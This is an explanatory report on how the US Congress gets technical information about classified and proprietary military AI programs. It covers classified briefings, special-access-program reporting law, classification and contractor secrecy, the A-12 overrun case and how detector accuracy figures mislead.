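# How legislatures obtain technical information about classified or proprietary military AI programs

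## What legislators need to know about military AI, and what keeps it from them

Legislatures set the budgets of armed forces and the rules those forces must follow. To do either for military artificial intelligence (AI), they need technical facts, such as what a system does, how often it makes mistakes and in what conditions it stops working. Few of those facts are public. Governments classify many of them, companies keep others proprietary, and some are hard to determine even for the engineers who built the system. Legislatures obtain them through closed briefings, reports required by law, weapons tests, audits, official investigators, whistleblowers and the companies themselves.

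The best-documented case is the United States Congress, which oversees the Department of Defense (DOD). President Trump rebranded DOD as the Department of War in September 2025, though only an act of Congress can formally change the name.

Technical information from DOD's engineers can pass through several bodies before it reaches an ordinary member of Congress. The defense committees (the armed services committees and the defense appropriations subcommittees of the House and Senate) write the department's laws and budget and receive most of its reporting. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch on Congress's behalf. An inspector general investigates a department from the inside and reports to its head and to Congress. DOD's testing office, formally the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees trials of weapons under realistic conditions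 and reports the results to Congress. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is responsible for AI policy across DOD and houses some of its largest AI programs.

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". DOD renamed CDAO to match on November 13, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's redesigned website names only its head and his deputy. DOD's spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven, the department's flagship AI program.

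### Military AI in 2026

Maven began in 2017, and its software picks out objects in imagery and video so that analysts know where to look. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, also draws on satellites, sensors, data brokers and social media, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York. Commanders use it to follow a battle and to find targets. Commercial language models like those behind public chatbots now also run on DOD's classified networks. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that Maven had already switched from Anthropic's models to other companies'.

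Much of the rest is office work. GenAI.mil, a portal for DOD staff, offers versions of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and the chatbot Grok. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, described staff using ChatGPT for planning, logistics and travel forms. Fortune (2026) reported that about 1.5 million of DOD's roughly 3.5 million personnel were using AI by June 2026. Weapons are at the other end of the range. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, mentioned projects for recognizing targets and seeing through camouflage.

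Nobody has published a complete list of DOD's AI use cases. DOD components had reported 378 by February 2026, according to CDAO officials cited in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). A use case is a specific scenario that uses AI, but all of Maven can count as one, so the total is a poor measure of scale. The officials were still gathering information and thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Other federal agencies have to submit inventories of their AI use cases, but DOD is exempt, as GAO noted in a review of generative AI.

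The Department of War's (2026) current AI strategy, issued on January 9, puts speed first. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He told CDAO to get the newest commercial models to the forces within 30 days of their public release. He also listed testing and certification among the areas where DOD must remove "blockers", and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

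That last power matters to Congress because the board can set aside a test or safety review at a monthly meeting if only DOD's own rules require it, but not if Congress has written it into law. The 30-day target creates another problem, since a careful evaluation may take longer than a model stays in service. Legislators could then receive an accurate report on a system that DOD has already replaced.

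The strategy requires project leaders to demonstrate progress every month and CDAO to track how fast DOD deploys each system, how much people use it and how it affects missions. But high usage is weak evidence that a system is right, and these reports go to the deputy secretary and an under secretary, not to Congress. Some projects appear only in a classified annex.

### Kinds of technical information

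Legislators first need to know that a program exists, and the annex shows that they may not learn even this. They also need to know its purpose, including, for a weapon, how much it does without a person's approval. The program's cost is often unclear. The Brennan Center counted at least $75 billion for AI-driven programs since 2016 and warned that the real total could be far larger.

A stated policy can easily be mistaken for evidence of what happens in practice. In April 2026, Trump told *Time* magazine that a human would always make lethal decisions (Good Morning America, 2026). To know whether that policy is followed, a legislator would need to know how long an operator has to consider each AI recommendation, what else the operator can see, and how often operators reject recommendations.

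Those questions are about performance, failures and limits, and producing that information takes technical work. Performance is what someone measured in a test or in the field. A failure is an event, such as a strike on the wrong vehicle after the software mislabeled it. A limit is a condition, such as heavy snow, in which the system works badly or nobody has tried it. Legislators need to know the limits as well as the failures, because a system that has never operated in snow will have no snow-related failures on file.

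Even correct performance figures are easy to misread. Suppose a detector scans 100,000 objects in satellite images, 100 of which are missile launchers. It finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other objects. That makes 95 correct flags and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of the objects it flags are launchers.

| | Launchers | Other objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
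| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,094 alarms, 95 are real, which is under 9%. The reason is that launchers are rare: 1% of a very large group of harmless objects far outnumbers 95% of a very small group of launchers. In general, if *b* is the share of objects that are targets, *r* the share of targets that the detector finds and *f* the share of other objects that it wrongly flags, then the share of alarms that are real is

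*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Now suppose the contractor tested the same detector on a range where one object in ten was a launcher. With 10,000 launchers among 100,000 objects, it would raise 9,500 true alarms and 900 false ones, so 91% of its alarms would be real. The software is the same in both settings, but a legislator who assumed the 91% figure held on the battlefield would overestimate the share of real alarms there by a factor of ten.

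Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The detector classifies 98,996 of the 100,000 objects correctly, so a briefer could truthfully call it 99% accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

A high average is also compatible with poor performance in some conditions. If nine in ten of the test launchers stood in clear weather and the detector found 99% of those, it could have found just 59% of the ones under snow and still averaged 95%. It is therefore useful to ask how common targets were in the test, what the weather and terrain were like, and what happens after an alarm. If analysts have time to check each alarm, 999 false alarms mean some hours of extra work, but they could lead to deaths if a crew has only seconds to decide whether to fire.

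Sometimes DOD has not collected the information legislators need, so no briefing or report can provide it. According to EconoTimes, three of the ten components that GAO surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

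### Classification

Where the information exists, secrecy is usually the first obstacle. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, set out three classification levels. Officials mark information Confidential if its unauthorized release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. Special access programs add tighter limits to those of the classification level.

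To see a classified document, a person needs both a clearance at the right level and a need-to-know, which the order defines as a determination within the executive branch that the person requires that specific information for a lawful government task. A Top Secret clearance does not entitle an analyst who works on submarines to see Top Secret files about drones. This is awkward for a legislature because the executive branch decides what legislative staff need to see in order to oversee it.

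There are good reasons to keep some technical facts secret. If the invented detector misses launchers under snow, an enemy who learns this can wait for snow or hide launchers under white tarpaulins. Before voting to pay for a system, a legislator most needs to know its limits, which are also what an adversary would most like to know. Details that look harmless separately can also reveal a secret when combined. Josh Wallin, a defense researcher at the Center for a New American Security, pointed out in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) that an adversary can do this with separate pieces of declassified information.

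But DOD also classifies a lot of material unnecessarily. DefenseScoop reported that officials, in an August 2026 notice to industry, blamed outdated tools for high error rates and frequent over-classification, and that hundreds of people have the authority to make the initial classification decision. In October, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of automated classification using AI, which could eventually become the department's single reference for such decisions. If it works, it might free material that never needed protection, but if it errs toward secrecy, it will over-classify faster than people did, and legislators would need information about this system too.

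Unclassified information can also be withheld from the public. GAO (2022) published an audit of DOD's AI strategies and inventory after removing whatever DOD deemed sensitive from an earlier, restricted version. The public copy of the DOD inspector general's evaluation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's AI governance and acquisition process (DoD OIG, 2025) also has redactions. Both reports concerned management rather than weapon performance, which suggests that protected information extends well beyond the details an enemy could exploit on a battlefield.

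### Company ownership

Private firms lead AI development. They reportedly invested more than $250 billion in it in 2024, according to a GAO report on how agencies buy AI. So much of what legislators might ask about is proprietary information, which a company owns and may legally restrict. This includes a model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it responds), its training data, and the results of the company's own tests.

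DOD's access to this information depends on the contract terms it negotiated. If a contract gives DOD no right to inspect the training data, DOD cannot give that data to a committee, and Congress would have to get it from the company. The wording of contracts therefore affects congressional oversight. GAO found that DOD was not prepared to collect lessons from its AI purchases, including lessons about data rights and testing terms, because its policies did not require it to.

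The public sees even less. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, writes in the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from a 2025 book, that the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records, does not apply to contractors, and that people outside government generally do not know what the contracts contain. Occasionally a dispute makes contract terms public. Anthropic wanted terms that would bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous lethal weapons, DOD insisted on "all lawful purposes", and the dispute ended up in court. Legislators learned from it which uses each side wanted to permit, but little about how well the models perform.

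### Technical opacity and the double black box

Even a committee with every clearance and the company's full cooperation could fail to find out why a system did what it did. Developers build a modern AI model through a training process that adjusts numerical weights until the outputs look right, rather than by writing out its rules one by one. Those weights do not translate readily into reasons. Engineers call such a system a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but can generally give only a partial account of what happens in between.

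Deeks calls the combination of national security secrecy and opaque AI the double black box. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks describes national security decision-making as already a black box, because it is secret and the executive is difficult to oversee. When opaque AI is added, outsiders cannot see the decision and the officials making it cannot fully explain it. Responsibility also becomes less clear, since the fault for a bad strike might lie with the commander, the operator, the engineers who trained the model or the firm that supplied the data.

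According to *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, members of Congress may not know why an AI-powered weapon failed, how much autonomy it had, whether it contributed to civilian harm, or whether analysts used AI to write a key intelligence report. As a result, they may not know which incidents to investigate.

A security clearance can get a legislator past the secrecy around an AI system, but it doesn't make it easier to understand how the system works. Testing is a useful but partial way around this opacity, since nobody has to understand a detector's inner workings to count its false alarms. Deeks's argument is therefore strongest for single decisions, such as why the software picked a particular truck. It is weaker for overall performance, where the obstacles are mostly ordinary ones, such as tests that nobody ran or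 results that Congress may not see.

Deeks, who wants a law to govern high-risk national security AI, notes that Congress has at times forced the government to disclose secret information. For example, Congress required the government to review significant opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on surveillance in secret, for declassification. Patel argues that the redacted versions have helped the public learn how some long-hidden programs work. If agencies could do that for surveillance, they can probably release more about AI than they now do. But Congress would have to want this, and Patel relays Deeks's doubt that it does. Both parties see AI as the key to winning a new cold war with China, so members have little desire to ask awkward questions.

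## Classified briefings and who may attend them

A member of Congress with difficult questions about a secret AI program can request a classified briefing, in which officials describe the program and take questions in a secure room. Briefings are quicker than written reports and can include details that DOD would not publish. But officials choose most of what they present, and the people best able to interpret it may not have permission to attend.

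### Arranging a briefing

Most requests come from committees, whose chair or staff ask DOD or one of the military services for a briefing on a particular subject. DOD also volunteers briefings, for instance when it wants money for something new. An ordinary member can ask too, but with less leverage. The Federation of American Scientists described a 2012 Air Force instruction that gives armed services committee members preference over members of other committees, with the chair and the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) first. A member who seeks records without a committee's backing gets the same treatment as any other requester.

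DOD then decides who will brief and what they may cover. Since October 2025, its legislative affairs office has controlled that decision. A memorandum that Hegseth and Feinberg signed on October 15 requires staff to get the office's approval before any official interaction with Congress (Department of War, 2025). The rule applies to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the combatant commands and the secretaries of the military services. It covers required reports, requests for information, informal views and "technical assistance", which appears to include a phone call in which a committee aide asks an engineer what a test result means.

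The memo exempts the inspector general and keeps the comptroller's office as the main contact for the appropriations committees. It also preserves employees' statutory rights to communicate with Congress. An engineer therefore needs no approval to take a complaint to a committee under a whistleblower law, but does need approval to answer the committee's questions as part of the job.

DOD spokesman Sean Parnell defended the memo in Axios' *Hegseth* as "a pragmatic step" toward more accurate and responsive communication and said it "does not change how or from whom Congress receives information". The senior Democrats on both armed services committees objected. In CBS News' *Hegseth limits Pentagon officials' interactions with Congress*, Senator Jack Reed said the memo raised serious questions about transparency and the timely flow of information. Representative Adam Smith thought it signaled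 an intent to restrict communication further.

Parnell's assurance is hard to reconcile with the memo's text. The same experts may still give the briefings, but an official who was not previously involved in every exchange can now delay or refuse any of them. A central office could also help by finding the right expert or catching contradictory answers from two parts of the department. Response times from before and after the memo would show which effect is larger, but neither Parnell nor the two Democrats gave any.

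The memo also ordered a 90-day review of DOD's dealings with Congress, for which every component had to list the offices that had "read in" members (formally admitted them to restricted programs) and the dates. DOD may have wanted the list because it did not know which members had access to which programs, though the list would also help anyone who wanted to reduce that access.

A committee could try to bypass DOD by inviting the contractor's engineers, who may know the system better than officials do, but this has also become harder. On November 20, 2026, Trump ordered federal contractors to consult the White House about inquiries from Congress and to withhold communications that the administration considers privileged, according to Associated Press' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). Inquisitr's *Trump orders contractors to notify White House before responding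 to Congress* (2026) reported that agencies must consider canceling the contracts of companies that disobey.

### Inside the room and afterwards

Members of Congress have access to classified information because they hold office, without applying for security clearances. The Air Force instruction described by FAS calls their clearances "automatic". This follows from the separation of powers, because if the executive branch could vet members, it could choose its own overseers. But automatic clearance does not give members access to every program. Members of the defense committees have access to nearly all of DOD's special access programs (SAPs). Other members need DOD's agreement, which it gives after consulting those committees' chairs and ranking members.

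Unlike members, congressional aides must pass a background investigation to get a security clearance. They must also have a need to know the information and, for a special access program (SAP), be read in to that program. The House and Senate limit how many aides in a member's own office can hold high-level clearances, so most cleared staff work for committees.

Each of these requirements shrinks the group that can attend. Suppose a committee has 60 aides, six of whom understand machine learning. If three of the six have the right clearance and DOD has read one of those three in to the program, the committee depends on that one aide to notice that a detector's "99% accuracy" means little when targets are rare. If that aide is away, the members may find the figure reassuring. Congress has few technical specialists, and the clearance rules make it harder for them to attend briefings.

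Participants leave their phones outside. Notes about classified material are also classified, so members and aides must keep them in approved storage and cannot take them home or email them to a specialist. This is a greater handicap for AI than for many subjects, because it is much harder to remember a table of error rates by weather, terrain and type of target, or to compare it from memory with last year's, than to remember that a ship will be two years late.

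After a classified briefing, members may discuss what they heard with colleagues and staff who have the same access. House members swear an oath not to disclose classified information except as the House authorizes. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings, so a member who read out a secret on the House floor would probably not go to prison. But members rarely use this protection, because the House could punish them and DOD might become less candid with the committee.

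Members who attend classified briefings can act on what they learn. A member who hears that a detector fails in snow can vote against its funding, request another test or put conditions in the classified annex to a defense bill. But the member cannot tell voters the reason, and cannot ask a university researcher whether the contractor's explanation makes sense unless the researcher also has access.

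### Special access programs and the law

Members can only request briefings on programs they know exist. Congress addressed this problem for special access programs (SAPs) in 1987 with a law that is now section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. According to the Congressional Research Service (1989), supporters of this and related proposals were concerned about the Pentagon's motives and its practice of keeping information from some members. They also thought Congress needed an informed debate about costs and problems.

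Section 119 requires the secretary of defense to send the defense committees a report on SAPs by March 1 each year. It must give the total budget request for SAPs and, for each program:

- a brief description and a brief discussion of its major milestones
- what it cost in each past year
- its estimated total cost, and its estimated cost in the current year, the budget year and each of the four years after that

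A second report, due by February 1, covers new SAPs. For each one, the secretary must explain why it needs special access, estimate its total cost and identify existing programs with similar technology or a similar mission. DOD cannot start a SAP until it has notified the committees and waited 30 days.

Under these requirements, a committee would learn that an AI program exists and what it costs, but hardly anything about whether it works. The law does not mention test results, error rates or the conditions in which a system fails. A program also counts as new only if no earlier notice has covered it. If DOD added an AI model to a surveillance program that began in 2015, the law would not seem to require a new notice, even if the model changed how the program chose its targets.

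The two annual reports may no longer be required. An editorial note in the code lists them for termination at the end of 2021, under a 2016 law that ended many recurring reports. Unless Congress later preserved them, only the other duties in section 119 remain, including notice before a program starts.

The secretary can also decide, case by case, to leave out particular information if including it would harm national security. The secretary must then give that information, and the justification for withholding it, to the chair and ranking member of each defense committee. The law defines these as the two armed services committees, the two appropriations committees and the two defense appropriations subcommittees. At most twelve people therefore receive the information, about 2% of the 535 voting members of Congress. Programs restricted in this way are known as waived SAPs.

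The waiver lets DOD protect exceptionally sensitive programs without hiding them from Congress altogether. The twelve leaders hold their positions because of seniority and party, so there might be nobody among them who can judge a technical claim about an AI program, and they cannot refer the question to a colleague who could.

The U.S. Code's section 119a, *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*, applies nearly the same rules to another group of secret programs. These measures are extra limits on access that DOD uses when ordinary classification seems too weak and a SAP unnecessary. Without section 119a, DOD could have avoided the SAP reporting rules by using these measures instead. Congress created the section in 2016, in the same law that listed the SAP reports for termination, but the code has no termination note for the annual reports that section 119a requires.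 The annual reporting duty may therefore now be firmer for these programs than for SAPs, even though they are less restricted.

Unlike section 119, section 119a lets the secretary start a program before the 30 days are up if waiting would cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. The secretary must then notify the committees within ten days of starting.

In 2021 Congress added a broader protection to section 119a. It forbids the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence to take any action that would limit the defense committees' access to classified programs, including SAPs. The October 2025 memo probably does not violate this rule merely by sending requests through one office. A refusal to discuss a program to which a committee already had access would be much harder to defend. But section 119a sets no penalty, so the committees would have to use their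 control of DOD's budget to enforce it.

Most other departments report their SAPs under title 50 of the U.S. Code, where a waiver has a weaker effect. The department can leave information out of its report but must still give it to the full oversight committees. Intelligence agencies follow separate rules under the National Security Act, which requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit notice of a covert action to eight people: the party leaders in each chamber and the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees.

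| Type of program | Who normally learns of it | Who receives information withheld from the normal report or notice | Can it start before Congress is told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOD special access program | Defense committees | Chair and ranking member of each | No |
| DOD program under alternative compensatory control measures | Defense committees | Chair and ranking member of each | Yes, in an emergency |
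| Special access program in most other departments | Congressional leaders and oversight committees | The same leaders and committees | No |
| Covert action | Intelligence committees | Eight congressional leaders | Yes, in rare cases |

An AI system may fit more than one row. Software that finds vehicles in satellite images could help an intelligence analyst write a report and a commander choose targets. The intelligence committees might then hear about the first use and the defense committees about the second, while neither hears how the error rates in the two uses compare.

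### Automated classification

Who may attend a briefing depends on how officials have classified its contents. Feinberg's October 2026 order gave DOD six months to begin a small trial of whether AI can make classification decisions, DefenseScoop reported. The Air Force's top civilian official will run the trial using the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed.

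In his memo, Feinberg blamed the current procedures for "trapping vital data in stovepipes". DOD also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. It did not immediately say which AI models the trial would use. If the tools label information more accurately, some technical facts about AI could be classified at lower levels, where more congressional staff could read them. But Wallin, the defense researcher, warned in DefenseScoop that under-classification can expose a capability or a plan to an adversary.

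Section 119 would limit the use of software to change the classification of special access programs (SAPs). The Secretary of Defense must normally describe and justify any planned change to a SAP's classification to the defense committees at least 14 days before it takes effect. If software proposed the change, a committee could reasonably ask for more justification than the software's output. It could also ask how often human reviewers disagree with the software, and in which direction, because a low overall error rate could hide a tendency to over-classify reports of failures.

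### The A-12

The Navy's A-12 is a well-documented case in which news of a secret program's technical problems did not reach Congress. The program, a special access program (SAP) from the beginning, was to develop a stealthy attack aircraft that could fly from carriers. General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas won the development contract in January 1988, with a ceiling price of about $4.8 billion and a first flight planned for June 1990.

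The main official account is the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991), which also summarizes the Navy's own inquiry. The first warning it describes from inside the defense secretary's office came in October 1989, when the office of DOD's comptroller, its chief financial officer, projected that development would run a year late and $500 million over the ceiling. The Navy secretary and John Betti, the under secretary for acquisition, disagreed, and the comptroller's office withdrew its draft before it reached the deputy secretary.

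In December, Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney ordered a review of four major aircraft programs, including the A-12. The contractors were already sending the Navy monthly cost reports. The Navy forwarded them each quarter to the secretary's office, which stored them under special access procedures. On March 26, 1990, Betti's deputy asked Gaylord Christle, a cost analyst, to examine the reports, which Christle had not been allowed to see before.

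Christle compared the figures with those of earlier aircraft at the same stage of development. Within a day or two he concluded that the A-12 would be at least $1 billion over its ceiling and at least a year late. His estimate came up in two briefings that Cheney attended, on March 28 and April 5, but nobody presented it as a serious warning. Betti considered Christle knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12. On April 17 Betti sent Cheney a memo that reported the contractors' views and left out Christle's.

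In testimony to Congress on April 26, Cheney projected that the aircraft would fly by early 1991 and that development would stay within the contract ceiling, according to GAO's *Navy's A-12 Avenger*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) recounted that eight days later the contractors told the Navy's program manager they would very probably exceed the ceiling. The manager's superiors decided not to tell the Navy's head of acquisition. On May 31 the Navy ordered six aircraft for $1.2 billion. The next day the contractors formally disclosed that the program was delayed, that they could not absorb the overrun, and that they could not meet some of the performance requirements. Cheney canceled the program in January 1991.

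The inspector general found no evidence that anyone in Cheney's office had intentionally suppressed Christle's estimate. Officials had failed to see its importance or had dismissed it because it differed so much from the Navy's figures. The inspector general criticized Betti for accepting general assurances without making the Navy or the contractors show where Christle was wrong.

Secrecy was only part of the cause. The Navy's inquiry concluded that the existing controls could have revealed the problems if officials had used them properly, and unclassified programs also run late and over budget. But secrecy made the mistakes harder to catch. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that secrecy kept Cheney's and the Navy secretary's staff away from the program, and that officials passed information orally and abandoned standard reporting. Christle needed only a day or two with data the department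 already had, which suggests that admitting one competent analyst earlier could have exposed the overrun months before Cheney testified.

The rules on notes also hindered oversight. In January 1990 a team of DOD cost analysts visited the General Dynamics plant in Fort Worth. Before leaving, they had to hand their notes to the company for a security review, and one set disappeared. The company later decided that the missing notes had contained nothing classified. The Department of Defense Inspector General questioned any procedure that gave a contractor control over the work of the officials overseeing it.

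Section 119, already in force at the time, required an estimate of the program's total cost, but an annual report that repeated the Navy's official estimate would have satisfied it. A similar failure could easily happen with AI. The equivalent of the contractors' cost data would be a test log showing that a model misses vehicles under snow. If DOD stored that log inside a SAP and nobody with access knew how to read it, the secretary could tell Congress in good faith that the model was working well.

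### Briefings on AI

The Senate has tried briefing its members on AI as a group. On July 11, 2023, about 70 of the 100 senators attended a classified session with senior officials from DOD, the intelligence agencies and the White House, the second of three AI briefings planned for senators that summer. Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says* reports that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, praised the session's candor.

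Such a session can introduce a subject to many members at once, but it is badly suited to examining particular systems. Most senators do not sit on a defense committee, so under the access rules the officials could not have discussed DOD's SAPs with the whole group unless DOD had agreed to admit the senators outside those committees. The briefing is more than three years old, so anything senators learned about specific products is out of date.

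More recent questions from Congress have relied heavily on the press. In February 2026 the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) published a letter asking Hegseth whether DOD had reviewed earlier incidents involving Grok before announcing that it would use the chatbot, whether it had compared Grok with other systems, and how it would protect service members' data. In March the Office of Senator Warren sent a letter asking how DOD would manage the risks of Grok in classified systems. Although Warren sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, the letter cited press reports about leaked conversations and weak safeguards.

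A public letter can cite only public information, so the letters can't establish whether the senators learned anything from classified briefings. Warren may have known more than her letter revealed. The letters do show that the press supplied enough detail for the senators to ask specific questions, including whether DOD had compared the alternatives.

In October 2026 Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to Trump to request a closed briefing about AI in military decisions. *Time* magazine had reported that in December 2025 Trump asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. US forces captured Maduro a few weeks later. AFP's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) noted that there is no evidence that the chatbot's answer determined the operation.

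The letter, which House Judiciary Democrats (2026) published, mentioned two other incidents. In one, US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Officials then found that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. In the other, an American strike on an Iranian elementary school killed at least 123 children. Press reports blamed the strike partly on overreliance on AI. The letter's evidence for both incidents came from news reports by CNN and Bloomberg.

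Raskin and Garcia wanted the briefing by November 11. They wanted it to cover how the White House preserves chatbot conversations, its contracts with AI vendors, how it detects violations of its rules, and how it protects data (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). They also asked about past chatbot incidents that had raised concerns. The White House does not appear to have replied publicly.

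Even a complete answer to the request might have revealed little about the school strike. The request went to the White House, but DOD would hold the targeting records, and most of the topics in the request concerned record-keeping and security. To investigate the strike, a committee would need to ask what the software recommended and how the operators checked it. The defense committees are better placed to ask than Judiciary or Oversight, because DOD's rules give them priority and access to most special access programs (SAPs).

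Raskin and Garcia also wrote as members of the minority, who generally cannot issue subpoenas on their own. Democrats will take control of the House in January 2027. Cortellessa (2026), in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, wrote that the two would be in line to chair their committees. As chairs they could seek to compel documents and testimony, but the administration could still claim executive privilege and take the dispute to court.

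### Do members need to know what to ask?

Critics sometimes say that classified briefings help only members who already know what to ask, and they are largely right. Briefers can answer every question honestly and still leave out the most important fact, and members cannot consult outside experts about what they heard. The questions in the 2026 letters concerned matters that journalists had already uncovered. A member who had not read the press coverage would have had less reason to ask whether a chatbot had helped write an intelligence assessment.

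But Section 119 requires DOD to tell the defense committees about a new SAP before it begins, whether or not anyone asks, and some useful questions require no inside knowledge. In April 1990, a member who had never heard of Christle and knew nothing about aircraft could have asked Cheney whether anyone in DOD had produced a higher cost estimate for the A-12. Cheney had attended two briefings where Christle's estimate came up, so an honest and careful answer would have had to mention it.

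Similar questions would work for AI. A member can ask what the worst result in any test was, which conditions nobody has tested, and whether any of DOD's own evaluators opposed deployment. A briefer who does not know can promise a written answer, which staff can compare with later reports. Judging the answers takes more expertise than asking the questions, especially if the briefer attributes the worst result to an old version of the model or an unrealistic test. A cleared specialist could ask how the new version differs and whether anyone has repeated the test.

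Good questions do not help if the briefer has wrong information or the member does not know that the program exists. To detect wrong information, someone with technical skill has to examine the underlying data, as Christle did. Not knowing that a program exists is a particular problem with waived SAPs, because DOD tells at most twelve leaders about them and only those leaders can ask questions.

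## Reports and notices that the law requires

Briefings usually happen on request, but Congress also writes reporting duties into law that require DOD to provide certain facts by a set date or after a set event. Many of these duties come from the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law in which Congress sets defense policy. Each act is named after a fiscal year, which begins on October 1. The FY2026 NDAA became law on December 18, 2025, and contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026).

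### From bill text to delivery

A reporting provision specifies the information Congress wants, the official responsible, the recipients, the deadline and whether the duty recurs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020) explained. It may also cover publication and the handling of classified material. Section 1535 of the FY2026 NDAA, a typical example, requires the deputy secretary of defense to report to the defense committees by January 31, 2027, on how DOD should prepare for very advanced AI. The report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, and DOD must publish the unclassified part, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

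Committees give DOD many other instructions in the reports that accompany their bills. These instructions are not law, but DOD usually follows them because the same committees will write its next budget.

After a bill passes, DOD has to find its new duties and decide who will carry them out. GAO's *Defense Management* (2022) describes how staff in the legislative affairs office read the acts and committee reports, typed each duty into a tracking system more than 20 years old, and assigned it to a part of the department. Officials said this could take three to six months. Some duties went to the wrong component. One component thought the office assigned more than 90% correctly, but another contested between a quarter and a half of the duties it received. Officials attributed the errors to ambiguous wording in the legislation and uncertainty within DOD about who was best suited to answer.

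At that pace, DOD would have assigned the duties in the FY2026 NDAA between mid-March and mid-June 2026. Section 1535 required DOD to set up a committee by April 1, so the formal assignment could have arrived after the first deadline. Many components don't wait for the formal assignment. Officials from seven of the 11 components GAO interviewed said they could find their own duties in days or weeks. DOD was also preparing to import lists of duties from the armed services committees, which should have shortened the process.

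The responsible office then writes a draft, which circulates within DOD for comments and signatures. Reviewers can catch mistakes, but they can also make a finding vaguer. An engineer might write that a detector misses 41% of launchers under snow, and the final version might say only that performance varies with the weather, which is true but wouldn't help a member decide whether to fund the detector.

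Officials must also decide which passages are classified, and this can be slow. In a separate review, GAO found that DOD took an average of 74 days to check GAO's draft reports for classified information, against a 30-day deadline. DOD may handle its own reports faster, because the people who write them already know the classification rules for the subject.

A classified annex lets DOD give Congress sensitive details without restricting the whole report. Anyone in Congress can read the main part, while the annex falls under the same clearance and storage rules as a classified briefing. For AI, error rates and test conditions are likely to be in the annex. A member's personal staff might then learn that DOD tested a system but not how it performed. They would still know that the annex exists and could ask a cleared committee aide to read it.

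When GAO did its review, most of the components it interviewed could deliver a finished report to Congress themselves. The October 2025 memo requires them to get the legislative affairs office's approval first. Before the pandemic, most reports arrived on paper, and committee staff told GAO they had no easy way to find old ones. Without the old reports, it is harder for staff to notice that an error rate has risen since last year or that DOD has stopped reporting it. DOD planned to build a database of delivered reports that Congress could search.

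### Periodic reports and event-triggered notices

Some reports are due on a fixed date, while others, often called notices, are due when something happens, such as the start of a program or a change of policy. Officials told GAO that about two-thirds of DOD's active reporting duties were of the second type.

Notices can be much faster than annual reports, but their absence is hard to interpret. If a committee has received no notice of a waiver by June, DOD may have issued none, or it may have issued one and failed to report it. A periodic report is due even if DOD issued no waivers, so DOD has to state that there were none, and a missing report is obvious.

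A notice also gives the committees more power if it comes before the event. DOD must notify them before it starts a special access program, which leaves them time to object. The law can make notice a condition of acting, as it does for some transfers of money between accounts. If the notice comes afterward, the committees can only ask questions or change the rules for next time.

### Autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09

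Congress has used both kinds of reporting to follow DOD's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. The directive covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by a person. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. As Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service has explained, a person could assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

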